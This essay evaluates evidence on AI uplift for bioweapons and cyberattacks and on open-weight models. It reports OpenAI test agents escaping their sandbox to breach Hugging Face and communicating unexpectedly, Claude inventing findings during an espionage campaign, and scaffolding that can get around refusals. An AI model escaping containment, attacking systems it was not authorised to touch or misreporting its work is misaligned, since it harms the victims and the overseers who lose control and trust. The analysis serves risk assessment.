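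Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, but with so few successes the margin of error is very wide. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which means the data are consistent with AI making people anywhere from roughly a quarter as likely to succeed to more than twice as likely.

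Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed, and outside forecasters had also predicted a clear advantage for AI. Far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had expected. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results were more favourable to AI. On the task of growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The difference was just short of statistical significance, but became significant when the researchers counted only people who attended nearly all the sessions. The AI group also got further through the tasks, with a higher share of people completing 21 of the 22 tracked steps. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on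 a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned that analysis, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

More than half the novices in the internet group learned to grow cells without AI, although specialists had expected the task to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge. This result is awkward for both sides. It supports the argument by Jia and colleagues that basic skills are easier to acquire than critics suppose, but it also suggests that people can acquire them without a chatbot. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A comment on *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that if people succeed both with and without AI, the situation is worrying, but safeguards on AI are probably not the way to reduce the risk.

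A later reanalysis makes it less certain that a lack of hands-on skill held novices back, as sceptics could conclude from the main result. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went through the participants' conversations and notebooks for SecureBio and RAND. They concentrated on a task that began with a design decision on a computer and continued with work at the bench. According to the original coding, 56 people in the AI group had got the design right and only 12 finished the task, which made the bench work look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had ordered both correct and incorrect materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had started the bench work with a design that could succeed, and 12 of them (41%) finished.

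Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given bad advice on the design, and that models from 2026 no longer made the same mistakes. They expect a new trial to find more uplift, which is reasonable, but only another trial can test it. The 41% probably makes the bench work look easier than it was, since people who chose the right design may have been more able to begin with. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledged that those who didn't choose it might have failed at the bench anyway.

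The reanalysis also weakens the case for alarm about the models of that time. Brent and McKelvey had judged even older models capable of guiding someone towards a weapon. The models available to participants included o3, which had outperformed 94% of experts on the virology test. If o3 or its rivals often gave novices wrong advice on a step that needed no manual skill, a high score on expert questions was a poor guide to how much a beginner would benefit. Hong and colleagues suggested that experts can spot a mistaken answer and ask a better question, while novices may not notice the mistake.

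The results are very different for work done entirely on a computer. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with a confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them. If the novices limited the models' performance, a system that does more of the work itself could be more dangerous than a trial of novices would suggest. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, adds that software built around a model can make it more capable and can sometimes produce help that the model itself would refuse to give.

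In another large study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon (2026) asked people with limited scientific training to write plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some used only the internet, some used a model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and then used it to make improvements. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had produced them. The model's instructions sometimes reached an expert standard, but the researchers confirmed a material benefit only for radiological weapons. For biology, even instructions of expert quality did not lead to a confirmed improvement in the written plans.

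| Study | Participants | Work tested | Result with AI, compared with the internet alone | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND exercise, 2024 | 45 people with varied expertise | Written attack plans | No significant difference | P = 0.64 |
| OpenAI study of GPT-4, 2024 | 50 biologists with doctorates, 50 undergraduates | Written answers about making a biological threat | At most a mild gain | Not statistically significant |
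| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory tasks | 5.2% finished the core tasks, against 6.6% | Ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Novices | Biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate | 2.63 to 6.87 |
| Gupta and colleagues | People with limited scientific training | Written attack plans | Material benefit confirmed only for radiological weapons | Benefit had to be statistically significant |

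A P value of 0.64 means that, if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. It does not show that the two groups were equal.

Bengio and colleagues wrote that controlled studies and new tests suggested AI could give "substantially more" help with weapons development than the internet, though larger studies still had to confirm this. The two studies from February 2026 came too late for them to include. Zhang and colleagues confirmed the finding for computer-based work, but Hong and colleagues did not confirm it for laboratory work. The chapter would have been more accurate if it had separated the two kinds of work, because its evidence that AI helps came almost entirely from computer-based work.

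Government laboratories could provide more independent evidence, and some have begun to. Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues (2024) reported in *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* that Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States had been assessing since July 2024 how GPT-4o could help people with routine laboratory work. The group, which included Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, saw a possible pandemic-scale risk well before the 2026 report. But some of the most relevant government evidence may never become public. Bengio wrote in the 2025 report that key evidence about malicious actors and the obstacles they face remains confidential to prevent misuse, so neither the sceptics nor their opponents can check it.

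### Why an average can hide the people who matter

Even a much larger trial that found no average effect would not rule out a serious threat, because a biological attack would require only one person or a small group to succeed, and they might be nothing like the typical participant.

Suppose one novice in a thousand had the talent and persistence to turn AI's advice into a working result. A trial of 77 people would have only about a 7% chance of including at least one such novice, but a million people with access to the same model would include about a thousand. Few or none of those would want to hurt anyone, but we would have learned almost nothing about them from the trial. A model might also help some users a great deal and mislead others, and these effects could cancel out in the average.

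Hong and colleagues looked for a hidden group of highly capable users and found no sign of one. On the cell task, the only one with enough successes to analyse, AI did not give more help to people with better reasoning skills or more experience of biology or chatbots. People who used the models more did not do better either. This is some evidence against such a group, though a trial of this size could easily miss one. The volunteers worked four hours a day and could not study at home. A committed attacker would not have those limits, but would have to find the materials and equipment that Active Site supplied to the volunteers.

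People with some training may be more dangerous than either novices or leading experts. Someone who can already work in a laboratory but lacks one piece of knowledge could gain the most from a chatbot, since a novice has too much to learn and an expert may need little help. Gupta and colleagues excluded people with a completed degree in a relevant subject, and Active Site excluded anyone with more than two weeks of practical experience in the main techniques, so neither study provides much evidence about this middle group.

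The evidence on trained users comes mostly from written exercises. OpenAI's early study included 50 biologists with doctorates and found no significant benefit from using AI. In 2026, Anthropic reported a clear benefit. Specialists who used AI scored an average of 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, although the graders did not consider even the best plans fully viable. Bengio and colleagues were right to leave open whether AI mainly helps experts or beginners, but much of the public argument and most of the trials have been about beginners.

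Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, described five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists had used Claude for biological research with potential for harm. Anthropic blocked the conversations. Gounder, a physician, wrote of being "very, very worried" and noted that no law had required the company to act. The cases make it harder to argue that only curious amateurs ask chatbots such questions, but they do not show that Claude gave the scientists an ability they would otherwise have lacked, which researchers try to measure in uplift studies.

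### What "could not rule out" means

The companies that added biological safeguards in 2025 each applied their own rules. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3, designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain weapons and use them. OpenAI did something similar for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 Thinking, which it treated as having "high capability" in biology. Google DeepMind gave an early warning about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The main safeguards were filters that check users' requests and the model's answers, and block anything that appears to concern weapons.

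"Could not rule out" is an unusual standard of evidence. Anthropic started by assuming that a model this capable might be dangerous, and required strong evidence before treating it as safe. In most scientific work, researchers assume that a treatment has no effect until strong evidence shows otherwise.

The possible effects in the laboratory trial ranged from a large reduction in people's chances of success to more than a doubling, so the trial proves neither that AI helped nor that it did not. Peppin and colleagues would ask for proof that it helped, and Anthropic for proof that it did not, even if they agreed on every number in the trial.

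Critics object that this reverses the burden of proof. Peppin and colleagues wrote before the companies acted, but they held that the case for restricting AI needs a precise account of how a model would lead to physical harm, and sound tests of that account. Under a "could not rule out" rule, a company can restrict its model without either. Worse, a poor test makes the rule easier to satisfy, because a vague result cannot rule out the risk. A company that never improved its tests could keep adding restrictions indefinitely, including filters that block legitimate researchers' questions.

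This is a strong objection to using the rule as evidence, but it counts less against the safeguards themselves. The burden of a filter is small compared with the harm of a pandemic, and a company can remove the filter if later evidence is reassuring. Ho and Berg, who strongly criticised the tests, still considered Anthropic "largely justified" because the danger was plausible and better evidence would take time. The balance would be different for a measure that was burdensome or hard to reverse.

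The filters may also protect less than the announcements implied. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused, despite the models' safeguards.

Ho and Berg worried that companies have a reason to test too little for biological risks or to report too little about them, because a company that finds one has to pay for safeguards and may have to delay a release. Sceptics worry about the opposite temptation. Ho and Berg suggested that outside bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute might be more trustworthy, but noted that these bodies test less often and may not get the newest models before release. The companies' admission that they could not rule out a danger carries some weight because it went against their commercial interest, but less than a published test that outsiders could check.

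The phrase would be more informative if researchers decided in advance how much help would count as dangerous. Gupta and colleagues did this by defining a non-expert, the kind of attack the plans had to cover and the improvement they would treat as material. A study can then rule out effects above a certain size. Hong and colleagues, for instance, could not exclude a doubling in success on a typical laboratory task, but their combined analysis made an increase of more than about 2.6 times unlikely for the novices and models they tested. They warned against treating that figure as a worst case, since models and users were both improving. The models in the trial were more than a year old by the end of 2026, and Rodriguez and colleagues had already found that newer ones gave better advice.

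## Did cybersecurity specialists find the cyberattack findings sound?

Researchers can study cyberattacks more directly than biological weapons because they can lawfully test a model on software, attacks happen every day, and AI companies can see some of what attackers ask their models to do. Even so, specialists found weaknesses in the evidence behind the 2026 report's findings. Some objected that too much of it came from AI companies and made familiar methods sound new. The findings were also arguably too reassuring about what AI could not yet do. The sceptics were right about parts of the evidence, but in July 2026 AI agents broke into a company without being told to. Five months earlier, the International AI Safety Report had identified no attack that AI had carried out from start to finish.

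Most responses are indirect. They concern Anthropic's account of a single campaign, or tests of the kind the report cites.

### Help for attackers, short of autonomy

In the cyberattack chapter, Bengio and colleagues described an attack as a chain of stages in which attackers choose a target and look for weaknesses, prepare the code they need, break in, and stay inside long enough to steal or destroy something. They found that AI could help at several stages, but people still planned the work and stepped in when the AI made mistakes. Inside Privacy, a blog from the law firm Covington, summarised the chapter as finding that AI plays its largest role in scaling up the preparatory stages.

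A model can be useful at every stage of an attack and still often fail to complete one alone, because errors accumulate. In a hypothetical attack with ten stages, a model that completes each stage 90% of the time and cannot recover from a failure would complete the whole attack only about 35% of the time. At 99% per stage, it would succeed about 90% of the time. A modest gain in reliability could therefore quite suddenly enable a model that had only been able to assist attackers to carry out attacks on its own.

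The conclusions also varied with the type of crime. Bengio and colleagues were most confident about AI's effect on phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving away passwords or money. They thought AI had very likely contributed to its rise, but phishing falls outside the chapter's scope and they included it only for comparison. They were less sure about the development of attack code, where AI seemed to matter less than other factors.

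The finding on autonomy changed considerably after the interim report, which judged multi-step attacks to be beyond AI's abilities. In the 2025 report, Bengio wrote that no published system had broken into a real network by itself. By 2026 the main doubt was about reliability. AI systems could probe networks for weaknesses on their own in a laboratory, but they often failed partway through longer attacks.

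### What the tests measured

Much of the evidence for this progress comes from tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' success for several years. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models began in 2025 to complete some tasks that typically require more than ten years of experience. AISI also found a large improvement on apprentice-level tasks, which suit someone with less than a year's experience. These results came out in December 2025, too late for the 2026 report.

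Other results came from DARPA's two-year competition, in which teams built systems to find and repair software flaws without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the teams' combined results.

| Test | Earlier success rate | Later success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level tasks set by AISI | 9%, late 2023 | 50%, late 2025 |
| OpenAI's high-school-level hacking puzzles, cited by Bengio | 20%, earlier model | 43%, o1 |
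| Cybench, a set of professional-level puzzles, cited by Bengio | 10%, March 2024 | 17.5%, June 2024 |
| Planted flaws found in DARPA's competition, all teams combined | 37%, August 2024 | 86%, August 2025 |

The first Key Update and the 2026 report are wrong to credit a single system with finding 77% of the planted flaws. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives 77% as the combined result of the seven finalists, which together found 54 of 70 flaws. DARPA later discovered that the true total was 63, which raised the combined result to 86%. The second-placed system, built by Trail of Bits (2025), found 28 flaws, at most 44% of those planted.

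The mistake exaggerates what one system could do and slightly understates what seven could do together. ComplexDiscovery (2026), a site for legal and security professionals, repeated the claim about a single agent, but TechInformed, a technology news site, used DARPA's corrected totals.

Even the correct figure is weak evidence of how well AI would attack a defended network. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the competition with some contestants among its contributors, reports that the systems had the software's source code and small test programs for feeding it inputs. Each team had about 143 hours and up to $135,000 worth of computing and AI credits, and no defender was trying to detect or stop its system. The teams also relied on language models to very different degrees. One mainly used conventional tools, which find flaws by running a program on large numbers of inputs,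 and used language models only to support them.

An earlier result shows how much a test's set-up can affect the score. The 2025 report includes a chart, based partly on DARPA's competition, in which OpenAI's o1 found 79% of flaws and the older GPT-4o found 21%. In the competition's semifinal, held the month before o1's release, all the teams together found only 37%. The chart is good evidence that o1 did better than GPT-4o on that test, but it doesn't reliably show what share of flaws o1 would find elsewhere.

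Bengio and colleagues acknowledged the general problem in the chapter. They wrote that success in analysing source code does not reliably carry over to targets whose code the attacker cannot see, and that most tests measure separate skills rather than a whole attack. The executive summary omits both caveats.

Tests can also make AI look weaker than it is. The 2026 report's example system solved nothing in PlaidCTF, a professional hacking contest. Three weeks before the report's cut-off date, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) published much better results in *GPT-5 at CTFs*, after entering OpenAI's GPT-5 in several elite contests. In one of the hardest contests of the year, GPT-5 came 25th, ahead of 93% of the human competitors and one place behind the team ranked third in the world.

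The same research group, Palisade Research, had run another contest between AI and human teams, described in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025). That contest is probably the source of the "top 5%" placing the 2026 report attaches to the DARPA result. Contest puzzles have known solutions and no one defending them, so GPT-5's success does not show that it could break into a bank. However, that success makes the PlaidCTF failure a poor guide to the best systems available when the report came out.

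### Who supplies the evidence of real attacks?

Evidence from real attacks isn't artificial in the way contests are, but AI companies collect much of it. The chapter cites four works for its finding that government-linked groups use AI to improve their attacks, and all four are marked with an asterisk as company publications. The same is true of 11 of the 14 works cited in its table of current threats.

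An AI company can see misuse only on its own systems, and it chooses which cases to publish. It may benefit from publicising a dramatic case, which advertises the power of its model and the vigilance of its staff. But admitting that spies used its product is embarrassing, and nobody else has the records. Bengio and colleagues accepted that such company reports are rarely enough to say with confidence whether AI caused a trend. According to TechInformed, the telecoms company Verizon made a similar qualification in its 2025 review of data breaches, attributing the evidence of attackers using AI to "the AI platforms themselves".

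Specialists also objected that people describe old methods as AI threats. TechInformed cited figures from the security company Mandiant, which found that intruders in the attacks it investigated in 2024 had most often first got in through known software flaws and other exploits (33%), stolen login details (16%) and phishing (14%). All of these methods long predate chatbots. An attacker who uses AI to write a phishing email may work faster, but the defences are largely the same. The chapter is consistent with this objection, since Bengio and colleagues found that AI had mainly made existing kinds of attack faster or larger.

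Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, gave one of the few direct responses. He told TechInformed that the absence of fully autonomous attacks "doesn't remove the risk", because attackers already use AI to find flaws and write code to exploit them, which lets them carry out more attacks with less expertise. NCC Group sells security services, so it has an interest in his advice to invest in better defences. But his point about the number of attacks is sound, because ten attacks that each need some human help can do more damage than one fully autonomous attack.

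The claim that AI lowers the expertise needed for an attack is less certain, and the chapter is inconsistent about it. In one passage, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI tools sold on underground markets lower the skill needed. In the table of threats, they wrote that it was unclear whether AI had enabled substantial attacks more sophisticated than the attackers could have managed alone. Both statements could be true if the tools are on sale but have not yet made much difference, but Bengio and colleagues did not explain this.

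### The campaign that Anthropic reported

The dispute over company evidence was sharpest in a case that became public just before the 2026 report's cut-off date. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described an operation that the company had detected in mid-September. Anthropic attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002, and presented the case as a "fundamental shift". The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work, with people making only the critical decisions. A few of the intrusions succeeded.

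Critics disputed how independent Claude had been and whether the operation was new in any important way, but few denied that attackers had used it. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group doubted that attackers could get such obedient and reliable work from models that regularly frustrate everyone else. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, thought the attackers had not invented anything; they had used widely available hacking software. Other researchers compared AI to earlier tools that had automated parts of attacks for decades without making them much more severe. The success rate was low, so the attackers might have done better with more human involvement.

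Outsiders could not check the account either. The trade publication SC Media asked how Anthropic had identified the group, how often the attacks had succeeded, and whether the victims or a government agency could confirm the story. It acknowledged that such confirmation often takes time. MITRE, an American non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of attack methods, later listed the case as *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* and described the group as having a "likely China nexus". The entry makes the case easier for defenders to study, but it is not independent confirmation, because it uses Anthropic's name for the group and appears to follow the company's account.

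Anthropic answered some of the criticism. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence work, told CyberScoop that he could not disclose everything that pointed to China, and acknowledged that people had put a lot of work into building the system that directed Claude. The company also corrected its announcement, which had greatly overstated how fast the attack ran. Anthropic had already conceded in its original report that Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as login details that did not work. The company considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

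Some outside evidence suggested that the company's account was plausible. According to CyberScoop, researchers at New York University had used a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. An AI tool from the start-up XBOW had also topped the leaderboards of companies that pay people to report software flaws. These results make it harder to dismiss the account as marketing, though they do not confirm what GTG-1002 did.

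The significance of the "80 to 90%" figure depends on what it measures. If it is a share of working time, a team that once needed 100 hours for an intrusion would need only 10 to 20, and could attempt five to ten times as many. If it is a share of actions, it is much less significant, because a program can perform thousands of simple actions while a person makes the few decisions that determine whether the attack succeeds. Anthropic did not publish enough for outsiders to tell which it is. Either way, people had chosen the targets and approved the main steps, so the case is better evidence that AI can help people run larger operations than that it can replace them.

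Bengio and colleagues used the case to show how far automation had gone. They were careful in the body of the chapter, where they wrote that "one AI developer reported" the 80 to 90% figure and did not name Anthropic or China. In the key information box, they dropped the attribution and wrote that at least one real incident "has involved" partly autonomous AI. They did not mention the researchers' doubts, the small number of successful intrusions or Claude's false claims in either place, although they described similar failures in laboratory studies. Anthropic was among the companies that reviewed the draft, but there is no sign that the company influenced this passage.

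According to Transformer, Bengio cited the campaign at the report's launch as an example of efforts to reduce risk falling behind. The case only partly supports that view, since Anthropic's staff found and stopped the attack, though its safeguards did not prevent it.

### Had the findings gone out of date?

A specialist could also complain that the chapter overemphasised what AI could not do. When the first Key Update came out, the report's own writers argued in Transformer that a single annual report could not keep up with the field.

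AISI's later measurements show how quickly the evidence became outdated. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, tracked the length of the security tasks that models could complete on their own. In November 2025, AISI had estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which would nearly triple it in a year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, which would increase the length almost sixfold in a year.

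At the faster rate, the length of tasks models could handle would have grown by about a third between the end of November, when the report's evidence stopped, and 3 February, when the report came out. That change is noticeable but too small to have made the chapter obsolete at publication. By July, the tasks would have been about three times as long as at the end of November.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both went well beyond even that trend, and AISI could not yet tell whether they marked the start of a new, faster one. The Mythos result undermines any reading of the chapter in which AI's weakness at long tasks would protect defenders for years.

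AISI's measurements do not show that Mythos could defeat a well-defended company. AISI took them on what it calls narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw or working out how a program operates without its source code. In a July 2026 comparison, AISI gave models five attempts at each task. A real attacker may also get several attempts, but each failure gives the defender a chance to notice.

### The breach of Hugging Face

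The events of July 2026 were closer to a real attack. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking abilities in an environment meant to be isolated. The agents got out, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Most of the activity came from a highly capable model that OpenAI used only internally, and the rest from GPT-5.6 Sol.

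In the report's terms, the intrusion was a malfunction rather than misuse, because nobody had directed the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI described it as an unintended result of their attempts to solve the tests. It therefore does not show that criminals or governments had begun to launch autonomous attacks. It is still relevant to whether AI can carry out an attack without a person guiding each stage, since the agents did so against a real company.

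OpenAI's account is also stronger evidence than Anthropic's account of the 2025 campaign, because OpenAI was admitting to a serious failure of its own and the victim was known. *OpenAI AI Models Breach Hugging Face During Security Test* (Underhill, 2026) reported in July that the models had acted autonomously. SC Media UK's headline, *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox*, suggests that people at first took the agents for an ordinary intruder. If so, the case illustrates Bengio and colleagues' point that the victim of an attack may be unable to tell how much of it AI carried out.

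The finding that nobody had reported an end-to-end attack was therefore accurate in February and out of date by late July. The related finding, that AI cannot carry out long attacks *reliably*, is harder to judge. Reliability depends on how often agents fail, and OpenAI was running many tests, so a single breach shows only that such an attack is possible. However, the breach was not the only surprise, as OpenAI found that its agents had been communicating with one another in unexpected ways since May and had caused an outage in an internal system in early July.

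The conditions also differed from those that most attackers face. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and it concluded that the protections on its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. An ordinary criminal with a subscription might therefore have been unable to repeat the breach. But OpenAI's safeguards would not constrain a government with its own advanced model, and OpenAI warned that attackers might adopt groups of autonomous agents. The breach, later the subject of a brief from the UN's scientific panel on AI, brought that possibility much closer than the 2026 report had suggested.

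### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

More capable agents do not necessarily give attackers the advantage, because defenders can use them too. The report does not settle which side benefits more, a question that is difficult partly because it has no agreed meaning. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) traces the idea of such a balance to international relations, where scholars have variously used it to measure stability, the extent of damage, or how difficult and costly it is to attack. Costs are also hard to estimate, and one of the paper's contributors had earlier found that estimates for offensive operations varied by a factor of a million.

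That paper considers nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and examines how AI might change each. It concludes that AI will strengthen some, weaken others and leave the rest unchanged, so there is no single answer to whether AI favours attackers or defenders. This supports the caution of Bengio and colleagues, but it also suggests that it would have been more useful to ask which defenders gain and which lose.

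AI has already helped some defenders. Google used an AI agent to find a serious flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, so that its developers could repair it before anyone exploited it. In DARPA's competition, systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a repair, at a cost of about $152 per task. DARPA arranged for all seven systems to become freely available.

But organisations also have to test and install a repair once it is written, and AI may not speed up those steps much. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that writing a repair for a newly discovered flaw takes ten days, installing it takes another 30, and attackers need 30 days to learn to exploit the flaw. The organisation is exposed for ten days. If AI lets defenders write the repair immediately and lets attackers exploit the flaw after three days, the organisation is exposed for 27 days. An organisation that installs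 repairs in two days would be safe in both cases. AI could therefore help defenders more than attackers with the technical work and still leave slow organisations in greater danger.

There is evidence that defenders have less time than before to fix flaws. According to the first Key Update, they now sometimes have only days after a flaw becomes public. In the 2025 report, Bengio noted that Heartbleed, a well-known flaw from 2014, left systems exposed for weeks after a fix was available. He expected a critical transition period in which defenders would have to work through large amounts of old code while attackers used AI to search it for weaknesses.

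*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper by two fellows at the Centre for the Governance of AI, applies this argument to "trailing-edge organisations", which depend on old software, have few security staff and are slow to install security fixes. Until now, many have been safe partly because attacking them was not worth a skilled person's time. If AI reduces the effort each attack takes, more of them will become worthwhile targets, and matching today's best defenders will not be enough because attackers will be faster too.

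Bengio and colleagues could have drawn on some of this reasoning, since the paper came out in August 2025 and the 2025 report had already discussed hospitals and small firms. Their 2026 chapter noted that critical sectors find it hard to adopt AI tools without assurance of their quality, a constraint attackers don't face. They nevertheless gave a single verdict of "uncertain" for attackers and defenders as a whole. That verdict is reasonable for a large technology company that can repair its software within hours, but the evidence already suggested that attackers had the advantage over a hospital that needs weeks.

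## What did advocates of open-weight models object to?

An attacker who downloads an open-weight model can run it offline, where no company can monitor or block the requests. Bengio and colleagues listed this among the limits of current defences against cyberattacks, and people who want to restrict open models often make the same argument. Advocates of openness consider the argument incomplete. They think nobody should restrict open models without showing that they let an attacker do more harm than closed chatbots, search engines and existing hacking tools already allow.

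This was a fair criticism of most of the research available in early 2024, and the report adopted much of it. It is a weaker defence of openness now, because open models trail the best closed ones by only months and companies have better safeguards on their closed models than they did in 2024. An open model of similar ability without safeguards therefore gives attackers more help beyond what they could get elsewhere.

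Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* cites the report as warning that future open releases will probably help even moderately skilled people carry out cyberattacks. The article also praises open models for the access they give to start-ups, teachers and independent researchers. But it doesn't compare what those attackers could do with and without open models, which is the comparison advocates ask for.

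Some advocates also suspect a commercial motive. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, accuses the makers of closed models of lobbying to "hamstring" their open competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, but companies that release or host open models have a commercial interest too.

### Marginal risk in six steps

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out the objection most fully. Its 25 authors included people from Hugging Face, Meta, Mozilla AI and the research group EleutherAI, though they wrote in a personal capacity. The paper adapts a threat-analysis method from computer security and divides the question of marginal risk into six steps.

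The table applies the steps to spear phishing, in which criminals send emails tailored to each victim. The last column gives Kapoor and colleagues' verdict on Hazell's 2023 study of the subject.

| Step | What an analyst should establish | What the phishing study provided |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would cause the harm, how, and with what resources | Complete. Low-skilled criminals plan the scam and leave the writing to a language model. |
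| 2. Existing risk | How much of this harm occurs without open models | Partial. It gave examples of successful scams but no estimate of their overall harm. |
| 3. Existing defences | What already prevents the harm | Missing. It had little on how well email services and operating systems stop such messages. |
| 4. Marginal risk | What open models add, given those risks and defences | Missing. It did not show that open models help criminals get past the defences. |
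| 5. New defences | How easily society could respond to the added risk | Partial. It described defences that use AI, but not whether anyone needs them. |
| 6. Uncertainty | Which assumptions the answer depends on | Missing. It did not examine the assumption that existing defences will fail. |

The answer also depends on what the analyst compares the open model with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a criminal can write 100 tailored emails a week by hand and that filters stop 90% of them, so ten arrive. With an open model, the criminal sends 1,000 a week and 100 arrive, 90 more than when writing by hand.

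But a closed chatbot might have written 950 of the 1,000, because a polite message about an unpaid invoice looks innocent. In that case 95 would have arrived anyway, and the open model would have added only five. If the closed chatbot's safeguards had blocked all but 200 of the requests, the open model would have added 80. Bengio and colleagues thought AI had very likely contributed to the rise in phishing, but a government can't tell from that finding how much phishing would fall if open models disappeared.

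Kapoor and colleagues examined seven studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found that only the one on child sexual abuse material covered every step. They added that an incomplete study may still be right, but does not by itself show that open models increase the risk.

They judged the marginal risk of open models considerable for sexual images made without consent. People had retrained open image models to depict particular individuals, many of the models could run on a phone or laptop, and users could easily get around the filters. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws. Hackers had long had free tools for the job, and when the researchers showed ChatGPT and Meta's open model Llama 2 the same piece of faulty code, both identified the problem.

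The low rating for cyberattacks has not held up well. It depended on the assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders, but models have since gone from explaining a flaw in a few lines of code to breaking into a company unaided. Kapoor and colleagues would have to redo that part of the analysis under their own sixth step.

Advocates can also point out that much of the report's strongest evidence on weapons and hacking concerns closed models. The spies in Anthropic's 2025 case used Claude, and the model that outscored virologists was OpenAI's o3. But Anthropic found the spies because it could see what they were doing, and nobody would have seen a group that ran an open model on its own computers. This weakens the argument, because the lack of comparable known cases involving open models is poor evidence that such cases are rare.

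### The advocates who helped write the report

Several of these critics contributed to the 2026 report. Kapoor and Bommasani were in its writing group, and two of their co-authors, Arvind Narayanan and Alondra Nelson, were senior advisers.

Kapoor had a more direct influence on the 2025 report. Ali reports in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* that Kapoor led the report's section on open models, which drew on a September 2023 workshop at Princeton. At the workshop, Kapoor argued that an assessment of open models should consider how much risk they add beyond that of existing technology. He gave the example of an exercise in which a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a language model to gather information relevant to a biological weapon. He said all of that information was also on Wikipedia.

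The example shows why a comparison is necessary, but it does not settle the matter, because public facts may still be hard for a beginner to find, select and put in order. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2026 that novices can do this faster with AI than with internet searches alone. But uplift trials have so far shown a clear benefit only for work on a computer.

The writing group also included Elizabeth Seger, who was on the other side of the argument. She was the lead author of a 2023 paper on the dangers of releasing highly capable models, and Kapoor and colleagues had judged its analysis of cyberattacks incomplete. The 2026 report cites that paper to support its statement that open weights can worsen misuse. Kapoor told Ali that the report was valuable partly because it brought together people with "wildly different opinions".

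Several organisations that favour openness had a chance to comment on the 2026 report before it came out. The published list of reviewers includes Hugging Face, Meta and the Mozilla Foundation, and it names Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, another of Kapoor's co-authors, as an informal reviewer. The Linux Foundation is not on the list. The list does not show what changes any of them requested.

Advocates of open-weight models have made mostly indirect arguments in public, many of them aimed at the American government. Hugging Face (2024) put its case to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that was reviewing open models. In a report published afterwards, the NTIA credited open models with bringing in researchers who have fewer resources, reducing the control of a few large companies and keeping users' data private, but it also warned of risks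 to security, safety and civil rights. In July 2026, 25 companies signed a letter defending open models, according to *Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft tell Washington don't kill open source AI*.

### What the three editions said

Kapoor and colleagues published their framework about three months before the interim report, which nonetheless had little on open release.

The 2025 report came closest to the advocates' position. Bengio weighed the benefits for research against the developer's loss of control over a released model, and reported the consensus that openness should be judged by marginal risk. He defined this as the extent to which a release would "increase or decrease" a given risk, which allows that an open model could make people safer.

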